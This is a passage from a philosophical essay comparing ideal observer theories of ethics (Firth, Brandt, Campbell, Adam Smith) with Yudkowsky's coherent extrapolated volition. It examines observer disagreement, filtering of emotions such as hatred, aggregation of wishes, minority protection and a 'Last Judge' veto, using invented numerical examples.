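No member of the parliament has lived all the lives in question, so each may overrate or underrate parts of its own life. If most possible paths drive a person insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". One reader also asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it settles conflicts between people's well-being.

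A commenter who refers to himself as Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, answered the objection about death in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He traced it to the way people judge gains and losses relative to their current situation, with losses typically hurting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose the adviser's life scores 100, yours scores 40, and you could raise it to 50. You see a gain of 10. If the adviser feels losses at twice their size and imagines moving into your life, your current life is a loss of 60 that feels like 120, and your improved life is a loss of 50 that feels like 100. Both lives therefore look terrible to the adviser, though both score well above zero.

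His remedy is to have the AI remove this dependence on position before it consults the adviser, and give the adviser an accurate model of how you would experience things. The adviser would then see that you would be delighted with 50. This is a good answer if the adviser's contempt comes from comparing your life with its own, but it does not help if the adviser has come to think, without any comparison, that your pleasures are worthless.

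The same commenter denied that the AI should simply adopt the feelings of a person's possible future selves. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but this is no reason to give him any now. He wanted the AI to ask how he would judge these future experiences by his present values, including how much weight those values would give to satisfying new desires. This could protect Gibbard's diner, who would judge by his present values that nausea at a picture of digestion is a poor guide to whether to have dinner. But present values may also be prejudiced, and the more authority they have over later reactions, the less a person can learn from those reactions.

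### Brandt's case for disagreeing observers

Even if idealization leaves a healthy reaction, it may not leave the same one in everybody. In 1955 Brandt argued that two observers could have all the traits on Firth's list and still react differently, because their emotional make-up could differ. The list excludes personal emotions but doesn't fix how strongly an observer feels the remaining ones.

Suppose that Owen stole Clare's rent money because a violent creditor had threatened him. Two observers know this, and both imagine Clare's evening and Owen's fear perfectly, but the second was born slightly more sensitive to fear. In invented numbers, Clare's distress scores 6 and Owen's fear 5, and an observer disapproves if the distress outweighs the fear. The first observer gives both equal weight and disapproves. The second multiplies the fear by 1.5 and does not disapprove, because 7.5 is more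 than 6. They disagree even though neither is ignorant, biased or inconsistent.

On Firth's analysis, "Owen's act was wrong" means that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. If one of the two observers does not, that statement is false, and so is "Owen's act was right", since the other disapproves. If "permissible" just means "not wrong", one lenient observer is enough to make an act permissible. Unless all ideal observers feel alike, the theory is therefore very lenient about what people may do, despite its strict requirements for who may judge.

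Firth replied that no research could rule out ignorance, self-interest and lack of understanding as the full explanation of people's moral differences. Brandt had done such research among the Hopi of Arizona, where he learned that children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them until they died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a belief that would explain why they reacted differently from him, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. Firth could still say that the adults had never fully imagined the bird's experience, or that Brandt had never fully imagined the adults' experience.

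This defends Firth against refutation but gives little reason to agree with him. If no research could show that ignorance does not fully explain moral differences, it is also hard to see how research could show that it does.

Disagreement among the observers would not make the theory relativist in Firth's sense, since its verdicts still would not depend on who is speaking. According to Campbell, B. C. Postow raised a worry of this kind in 1978, and Firth dispelled it the same year. But the theory does imply that an act is neither right nor wrong whenever the observers disagree about it.

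### What "otherwise normal" adds

The last item on Firth's list, that the observer is otherwise a normal human being, is the most obvious reason to expect agreement. A normal human being has some pity, some anger and some fondness for children, and doesn't admire cruelty. Without this requirement, the list would allow minds that knew everything and felt nothing, or had feelings unlike any of ours. Another attraction, which Campbell mentions, is that learning what a recognizable but better-informed version of yourself would do may move you more than the verdict of an alien mind.

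But normal people vary. Some forgive more quickly than others, and some care much more about loyalty. If an ideal observer can have any normal temperament, Brandt's two observers both qualify and the disagreement returns. The observers may agree if we require the average temperament instead, but then we have to say which population we are averaging and why its average should settle what is right.

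Campbell's benevolent observer avoids this because its psychology is as simple as possible. He counts two observers as distinct only if they would react differently in at least one situation. He suspects that only one observer of his kind is possible, because he can't see what would make two of them differ, but he admits that we need a better theory of minds to settle this. Benevolent observers may differ more than he expects, since two people can care equally about everyone and still disagree about how many mild headaches are as bad as one broken leg.

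He also considers keeping normal human observers but counting only the reactions they all share. This removes individual quirks, but also most of what made the observers recognizably human, so he thinks we might as well start with the simpler observer. In a variant in one of his footnotes, an act is obligatory when the observers all agree on it, and we are free to choose when they don't.

A theory of right and wrong can perhaps allow some disagreement. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's view that if ideal observers would agree about only some issues, the truth lies between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Adam Smith accepted similar variation in manners. He thought politeness that would be highly esteemed in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and a Polish nobleman's careful housekeeping would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. On Ben-Moshe's reading, each society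 can have its own impartial spectator for such matters, while a universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide everywhere.

Another response is to combine the observers' preferences into one verdict, which Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, treats as a problem like those in the theory of voting. Majority rule can fail even with three observers. Suppose they rank three ways of dealing with Owen:

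- The first prefers forgiving him to making him repay, and making him repay to evicting him.
- The second prefers making him repay to evicting him, and evicting him to forgiving him.
- The third prefers evicting him to forgiving him, and forgiving him to making him repay.

Two out of three prefer forgiveness to repayment, two out of three prefer repayment to eviction, and two out of three prefer eviction to forgiveness. Whichever option we choose, a majority prefers another. A rule other than majority preference could settle the choice, but the choice of rule would then help decide what is right.

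### When humanity wants nothing in particular

Yudkowsky planned for disagreement from the start. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI is to act only where people's wishes cohere without too much spread or muddle. The result may be that humanity, even after more knowledge and reflection, wants nothing coherent about some question, or about any.

This would disappoint its designers but not refute their proposal, because an AI can decline to act and people can go on as before. A theory of right and wrong has no equivalent option. If the ideal observers are divided over whether Clare should report Owen to the police, she still has to report him or not. She can treat the lack of a verdict as permission to do either, but that is a substantial conclusion about what she may do, and the observers did not reach it.

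Inaction isn't always neutral for the AI either. If people's extrapolated wishes diverge on whether to stop a slow famine, an AI that does nothing lets it continue. Muehlhauser and Williamson's distinction also applies here. A divided result may mean that people have no shared values on a question, or that the AI extrapolated their values badly. A programmer who sees such a result can check for bad extrapolation before accepting that people have no shared values on the question.

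### What observation could tell us

We can't study an ideal observer directly, but some smaller observations bear on each of these questions. To find out whether vividness corrects feelings or merely changes them, researchers could give people the same facts in different forms. If a film and a written report led to different feelings, and the difference remained however long people spent on both, we would have reason to doubt that vivid exposure reveals a single informed response. Researchers could also ask people who lost a feeling through repeated exposure whether they can point to something they learned, or only to having got used to the exposure.

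Detachment can be studied in people who have lived in very different conditions. We could ask those who grew up poor and became rich whether their early lives were worth living, and compare their answers with those of people who are still poor. If the newly rich were consistently more scornful of poor lives, and could not name anything that the poor had overlooked, Sobel's worry would look more realistic. But they have experienced only two conditions, so even a reassuring result would tell us little about an adviser who had lived thousands of lives.

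Philosophers have argued most about whether people's reactions would converge, but there has been little direct testing. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that claims about what we have reason to do can be true only if fully rational people would come to share their desires. In *The Moral Problem*, he expressed some confidence that they would, partly because moral argument tends to win people over. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith justifies neither claim.

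People who argue until they agree may have found the better view, or they may have got tired, deferred to the cleverest speaker or adopted their friends' opinions. Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together" makes these explanations hard to tell apart, since people also pick up one another's prejudices by growing up together. Separate groups would give better evidence. If several groups with different starting views learned the same facts, imagined the same experiences and reached the same feelings without any contact, social pressure between them could not explain their agreement.

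How disagreement changes with each round of information would also matter. Suppose people rate how wrong an act is on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 20 points. After successive rounds of information, it falls to 12, 9, 8.5 and 8.4. Ignorance evidently explained much of the disagreement, but the remainder is hardly shrinking. Firth could attribute it to facts nobody has yet supplied. Each further round that left it in place would make Brandt's explanation, a difference in emotional make-up, more likely.

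## Which emotions to leave out, and who decides

If two people know all the facts and still feel differently about Owen's theft, anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide which feelings count. Firth bars every ideal observer from having emotions that depend on who somebody is. In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the emotions left out depend on how each person, on reflection, wishes to be different.

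### Three emotions and two filters

Nadia loves her son Sam, and wouldn't love another boy in the same way, however closely he resembled Sam. We can compare her love with the hatred that Fred and Greg feel for Steve. Fred wishes he didn't hate Steve, while Greg is proud of it.

| Emotion | Can Firth's observer share it? | Does it stay in CEV? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia's love for Sam | No, because it depends on who Sam is | Yes, because she would not want to lose it |
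| Fred's hatred, which he disowns | No, because it depends on who Steve is | No, because he would still want to be rid of it if he knew more |
| Greg's hatred, which he endorses | No, because it depends on who Steve is | Yes, unless more knowledge and thought would change his mind |

The filters give the same result only in Fred's case. Firth's rule seems to treat a mother's love the same way as a grudge, and critics have attacked him for this.

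*Decision Procedures, Standards of Rightness and Impartiality* (Stark 1997) examines a story told by John Kekes. Mr. Jones, a middle-aged bank manager, takes to dancing all night in discos, hitch-hiking to California and having casual affairs. Mrs. Jones is worried and angry, and wants to do what is morally right. Kekes thinks Firth would have her reason like a stranger with no special interest in Mr. Jones, and so ignore the fact that he is her husband.

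Stark replies that Kekes has confused a standard of rightness, an account of what makes acts right, with a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. Many utilitarians use this distinction when they hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise people not to calculate happiness. Firth's observer is part of a standard. Its impartiality helps determine which moral principles are true, and one of these may be that a wife is entitled to give her own marriage special weight. Kawall, reporting Stark's argument, adds that an omniscient and impartial observer could well approve of people who favour those they love.

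So we also need to know how the observer would react to people who act on these emotions. When Sam has a fever, Nadia sits up with him all night, which she wouldn't do for the boy next door. The observer can distinguish love from a grudge without feeling either, because it can approve of Nadia, and of Martin for standing by his sister, and disapprove of Greg if he slashes Steve's tyres.

Stark's argument shows only that the observer *could* approve of partial care. Whether the observer would, and how much partiality it would accept, depends on what it feels. Suppose Nadia gets Sam a job by throwing away a better candidate's application. An observer who also imagines the candidate waiting for a letter would probably object, but Firth has no separate principle for when favouring one's family becomes unfair.

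Nadia loves Sam and wants him to have the last bed on a children's ward, but another mother wants it just as much for her daughter. Under CEV, the AI has no reason to act on either wish, because neither has general support. Both mothers, along with nearly everyone else, want the ward to have enough beds. Particular names thus tend to drop out of both theories. Firth removes them before the observer reacts, whereas in CEV they drop out because people's wishes conflict.

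The second method is less reliable. If the other child is an orphan, Sam's parents, grandparents and cousins all want him to have the bed, while the girl has only her own wishes and the goodwill of strangers. Simply adding up everyone's wishes would favour Sam because more people love him. Firth's observer would also imagine the relatives' grief, but would have no attachment of its own to Sam. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI set a few background rules than manage individual lives, so it might never assign a bed. But people could still support rules that favour those with large families.

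CEV is sometimes stricter than Firth's test. It may drop the young soldier's pity for his prisoners, but Firth's observer can share that pity, because he feels it for cold and frightened people whoever they are. If someone is ashamed of their disgust at disfigured faces and would stay ashamed, CEV also drops that disgust, while Firth's test lets it through.

### Compassion without hatred

Yudkowsky sees no need to change CEV so that it extrapolates people's compassion and leaves out their hatred, though this may seem an obvious improvement. The judgment that compassion is better than hatred is itself human, he argues, so the AI will find it in everyone who makes it, as part of their wish to be better. He gives much the same answer to people who call humanity rotten.

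There is good reason not to choose by hand which emotions to leave out, because a designer who writes in a preference for kind emotions fixes that preference as it stands at the time. He might class indignation with hatred and remove both, and the AI would then ignore our anger at guards who starve prisoners for fun. If the AI extrapolated the designer's judgment instead, it could draw the distinction between the two that he would have drawn after another week's thought.

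Michael Prinzing instead proposes that we instruct a superintelligent AI to love humanity. He worries about "perverse instantiations", in which a machine achieves a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Love is a more promising goal than making people smile, but somebody still has to decide what love involves, including whether a loving AI would let an adult smoke.

However, Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show that compassion will prevail. Greg admires people who never drop a grudge, and his admiration is human too. CEV includes both judgments and initially favors neither. If Greg's view were widespread and survived reflection, the designer who wrote in compassion would have been right to worry.

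Yudkowsky accepts this risk because of what he would want other designers to do. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build such an AI and honestly afraid of ruining the future. They would have their own list of good emotions, perhaps with religious zeal at the top. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's volition instead of relying on their list, so he follows the same advice.

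Yudkowsky treats Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world, in a similar way. Dennis may suggest principles, but Yudkowsky will delete Dennis's name from them before considering them. This is very close to Firth's ban on interests that depend on a proper name, except that Firth applies the ban to the observer's own feelings, while Yudkowsky applies it only to arguments about how to build the AI. Once the AI is running, the extrapolation includes Dennis's wish to own the world, without removing the reference to Dennis.

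The al-Qaeda argument also works only on people who suspect they may be wrong. Yudkowsky stipulates that his imaginary terrorists have this suspicion, but Greg doesn't have it, at least about grudges.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that anyone who wants to align an AI with good values has to deal with evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. For example, we may be suspicious of strangers because suspicion helped our ancestors survive. Dale and Saad think that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

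If they are right, selection may have distorted our preference for compassion too, so the fact that it comes from human minds is not much comfort. CEV offers some protection, since people who knew more would know how their feelings evolved. A man who learns why he is suspicious of foreigners may become less suspicious. But he could also learn how his love for his children evolved, and most of us would not want him to love them less, so the facts about evolution don't show which feelings he should give up.

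### If only a fifth of people are nice

Yudkowsky himself raised the hardest case for his answer, which is that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice after extrapolation. They might be enough to produce all the famous acts of kindness, since people like to retell such acts and few historians interview the rest. He thinks most people want to be better, because the wish seems to exist in every culture, but he calls this "worthless reasoning" because it rests on intuition.

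*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* gives some reason for hope by arguing that people exaggerate the depravity of their political enemies, much as true-crime podcasts exaggerate that of criminals. But the 80% in Yudkowsky's case could be pleasant neighbours who don't much care what happens to anyone outside their own circle.

Selfishness would keep the 80% from voting for their own misery, but not from permitting the torture of conscious beings. The 80% might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%, or make sure that the 20% grew up as selfish as everyone else. This last possibility is especially bad for CEV, because it would destroy the wish to be better in the people who still had it.

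Yudkowsky wouldn't add a safeguard to the procedure to rule this out, because every addition creates another chance of error and might forbid something that made more sense than he realized. He also thinks he would be ashamed if he had interfered out of distrust and humanity turned out to be kind. He would let the programmers shut the process down, but not alter it to get the result they want.

The off switch could be a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. Arbital suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then learn only that the judge had rejected the outcome, and couldn't keep adjusting the procedure until they liked the result.

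The Last Judge is a non-ideal observer whose reaction decides whether a future goes ahead. If Yudkowsky is right, even a good future will contain something that horrifies this person. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks look at their own extrapolated future and recoil because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. The judge may stop a good future by trusting such horror, or approve a terrible one after learning to ignore it.

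Yudkowsky imagines an AI that follows each infant's own extrapolated wishes. It might turn infants into something other than human adults, because six-month-olds don't have the adult idea that they ought to grow up. The Last Judge would see the weeping parents, read the philosophers' justifications, and have to decide, alone and in one sitting, whether the parents' grief was a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all the answers right.

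A veto also doesn't settle what to do instead. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that the idea doesn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at, because we can't reliably tell a good aim from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction. The Last Judge would presumably have the same problem. He would catch a future full of paperclips but might miss a subtler failure.

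If the judge says no, Yudkowsky would let the programmers extrapolate an idealized generic human instead, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of genetically varied people who are all very nice. He would allow about three tries. Choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits (one bit is a single yes-or-no choice), so the programmers would have very little control over the result. Sixteen options would take 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needed that many tries should rethink the whole strategy.

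These alternatives bring CEV much closer to ideal observer theory. The generic human resembles Firth's otherwise normal observer, and the push toward altruism plays the same role as Campbell's benevolence. If real people's extrapolated volition turned out badly enough, Yudkowsky would be choosing good emotions in advance, and Harrison's complaint about rigging the election would apply to him too. He could reply that he would hold an honest election first and allow himself only two more.

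### Does hatred cancel out?

Yudkowsky also expects good results because he expects love to influence them more than hatred does, even if the world contains as much hatred as love. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, he writes, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their wishes work against each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, "coherent like the photons in a laser".

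We can test this with an invented population of 100 people. Those who hate a group want the AI to harm it, members of the group want the AI not to, and everyone else is indifferent. For now, every wish has equal weight.

| Who hates whom | For harming the group | Against | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 people hate another 30, who hate them back | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 people hate the other 40, who hate them back | 60 | 40 | +20 for harming the 40 |
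| 90 people hate the same 10 | 90 | 10 | +80 |

In the first case the hatred cancels and neither group gets its way, as Yudkowsky expects, but only because the groups are the same size. In the second the hatred is still mutual, but the larger group wins. In the third, the wishes of 90 people agree almost as well as if they had all loved each other. Yudkowsky's examples are pairs of large groups, but there have also been many small minorities whom all their neighbours despised.

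Wishes based on love can also conflict. If 30 villagers want the region's only hospital in their village because they love their families, and 30 people in the next village want it in theirs for the same reason, the two sets of wishes cancel out. Gandhi's love coheres because it is for everyone. Wishes cohere when they can all come true together, whatever emotion they come from. Mutual hatreds fail this test, but a hatred of a small group that everyone else shares passes it, apart from the victims' objections.

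Yudkowsky relies on cancellation, but he also expects people to agree more if they know more. For example, the 90 might hate the 10 because they believe a false story about a poisoned well. If 50 of them learn the truth and become indifferent, 40 people still want to harm the 10 and only 10 object, for a balance of +30. The 10 are safe only if enough of the 50 come to care about them. If all 50 do, 60 people object and the balance is −20. Knowledge can remove a reason for hatred without making people care, which is the same gap that Campbell found in Firth's observer.

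Growing up farther together might give the 90 this concern, since it is harder to despise someone you sat next to at school. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, and thinks we may not want it to include some other social forces. But the 90 may have learned their hatred by growing up with one another, so this condition helps the 10 only if the 90 grow up with them too.

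Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one. With 90 people for and 10 against, each objection would have to count more than nine times as much as each vote in favour to block the agreement, unless the objectors feel more strongly. Suppose the 10 object with strength 1, the 90 feel hatred with an average strength of 0.2, and objections count double. The 10 have 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 and the 90 have 90 × 0.2 = 18, so the objectors narrowly block the agreement. If the hatred averaged 0.3, the 90 would have 27 and win.

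A rule that favours objections can also hurt the 10. Their neighbours may be willing to attack them without the AI's help, as long as it doesn't intervene. The 10 would then be asking the AI to act, and the 90 would be objecting. Yudkowsky does say that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen, and stopping a massacre is a kind of prevention. But the 90 could say that they want to prevent a powerful machine from interfering in their affairs. Yudkowsky later moved these rules out of the starting procedure.

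Yudkowsky adds that he would refuse to help people get some things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them, and he thinks a CEV should refuse too. This would protect the 10 if it worked, but the refusal would have to come from something other than the sum of people's wishes, and he offers it only as his own opinion.

### Counting only concern or consent

Thomas Cederborg, whose objection about extreme malice Yudkowsky accepted in 2023, suggests a rule that deals with hatred more directly. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he argues that the problem arises because nobody has any real influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. For example, Steve has one vote among billions on whether the AI should act on other people's wish to hurt him. Cederborg would have the AI count a wish about Steve only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being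 or Steve approves of counting it.

Under this rule, Nadia's wish for Sam to recover counts, but Greg's wish to hurt Steve doesn't, whether or not he is proud of it. The 90 can't combine their wishes against the 10. Like Firth's rule, this one is the same for everyone, but it excludes wishes because of the harm they aim at, not because they involve a particular individual, so it also excludes the hatred of left-handed people that Firth's definitions allow.

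However, the rule would exclude some wishes that many of us think justified. Clare wants Owen to face some penalty for stealing her rent, but her wish doesn't come from concern for him, and he is unlikely to consent. Freed prisoners may want their guards to go to jail. The AI could still consider the safety of future prisoners, but not the kind of resentment that Adam Smith thought an impartial spectator would share. The rule also depends on what counts as concern, since a fanatic may sincerely believe that pain will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg thinks that any common-sense reading of the rule would solve the problem he raised, and the fanatic's case is a fair test of that claim.

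A later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that the problem is inherent in the idea of an AI that does what a group wants. If so, Cederborg's rule replaces CEV rather than repairing it. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since the rule amounts to one of the rights he refused to write into the starting procedure.

### Where each filter gets its authority

Firth's rule needs a defence that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, because it determines whose feelings count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that impartiality in the broad sense is a formal notion, while moral impartiality is a substantive one about which philosophers disagree considerably. Someone who thinks loyalty is central to morality can fairly ask why the ideal judge should have none.

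Stark offers a partial answer. If such a critic only objects to people having to think impartially in daily life, Firth can agree with him. If he also rejects impartiality in the justification of moral principles, he must accept drastic changes in moral theory, which she says have "quite worrisome implications". This makes the rule harder to reject, but it doesn't prove the rule correct.

CEV leaves these judgments to people, so it can't guarantee good ones. Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable that nothing in the design ruled out a cruel majority. Yudkowsky replied that even our conviction that a right holds whatever anyone thinks of it exists only in our minds, so an AI has nowhere else to look for it. He saw no cure for the discomfort short of taking over the world. He guessed that people would add a bill of rights themselves once they could rewrite the procedure, which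 would protect minorities if the majority were decent enough to want it.

I find this persuasive as a reason to distrust programmers, but their modesty doesn't protect a minority like the 10 people whom everyone hates. Those people would do better under Firth's rule if their neighbours' hatred depended on who those 10 were, and better still under Cederborg's.

CEV also relies on at least one rule that doesn't come from extrapolation. Its designers have to decide whose wishes count before the AI can work out what anyone would want, and they choose to include everyone alive and give no one extra votes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His defence is that programmers have no right to a larger say than anyone else and shouldn't behave like jerks. Like Firth's rule, this defence appeals to impartiality, and Greg or Dennis could reject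 it for the same reasons.
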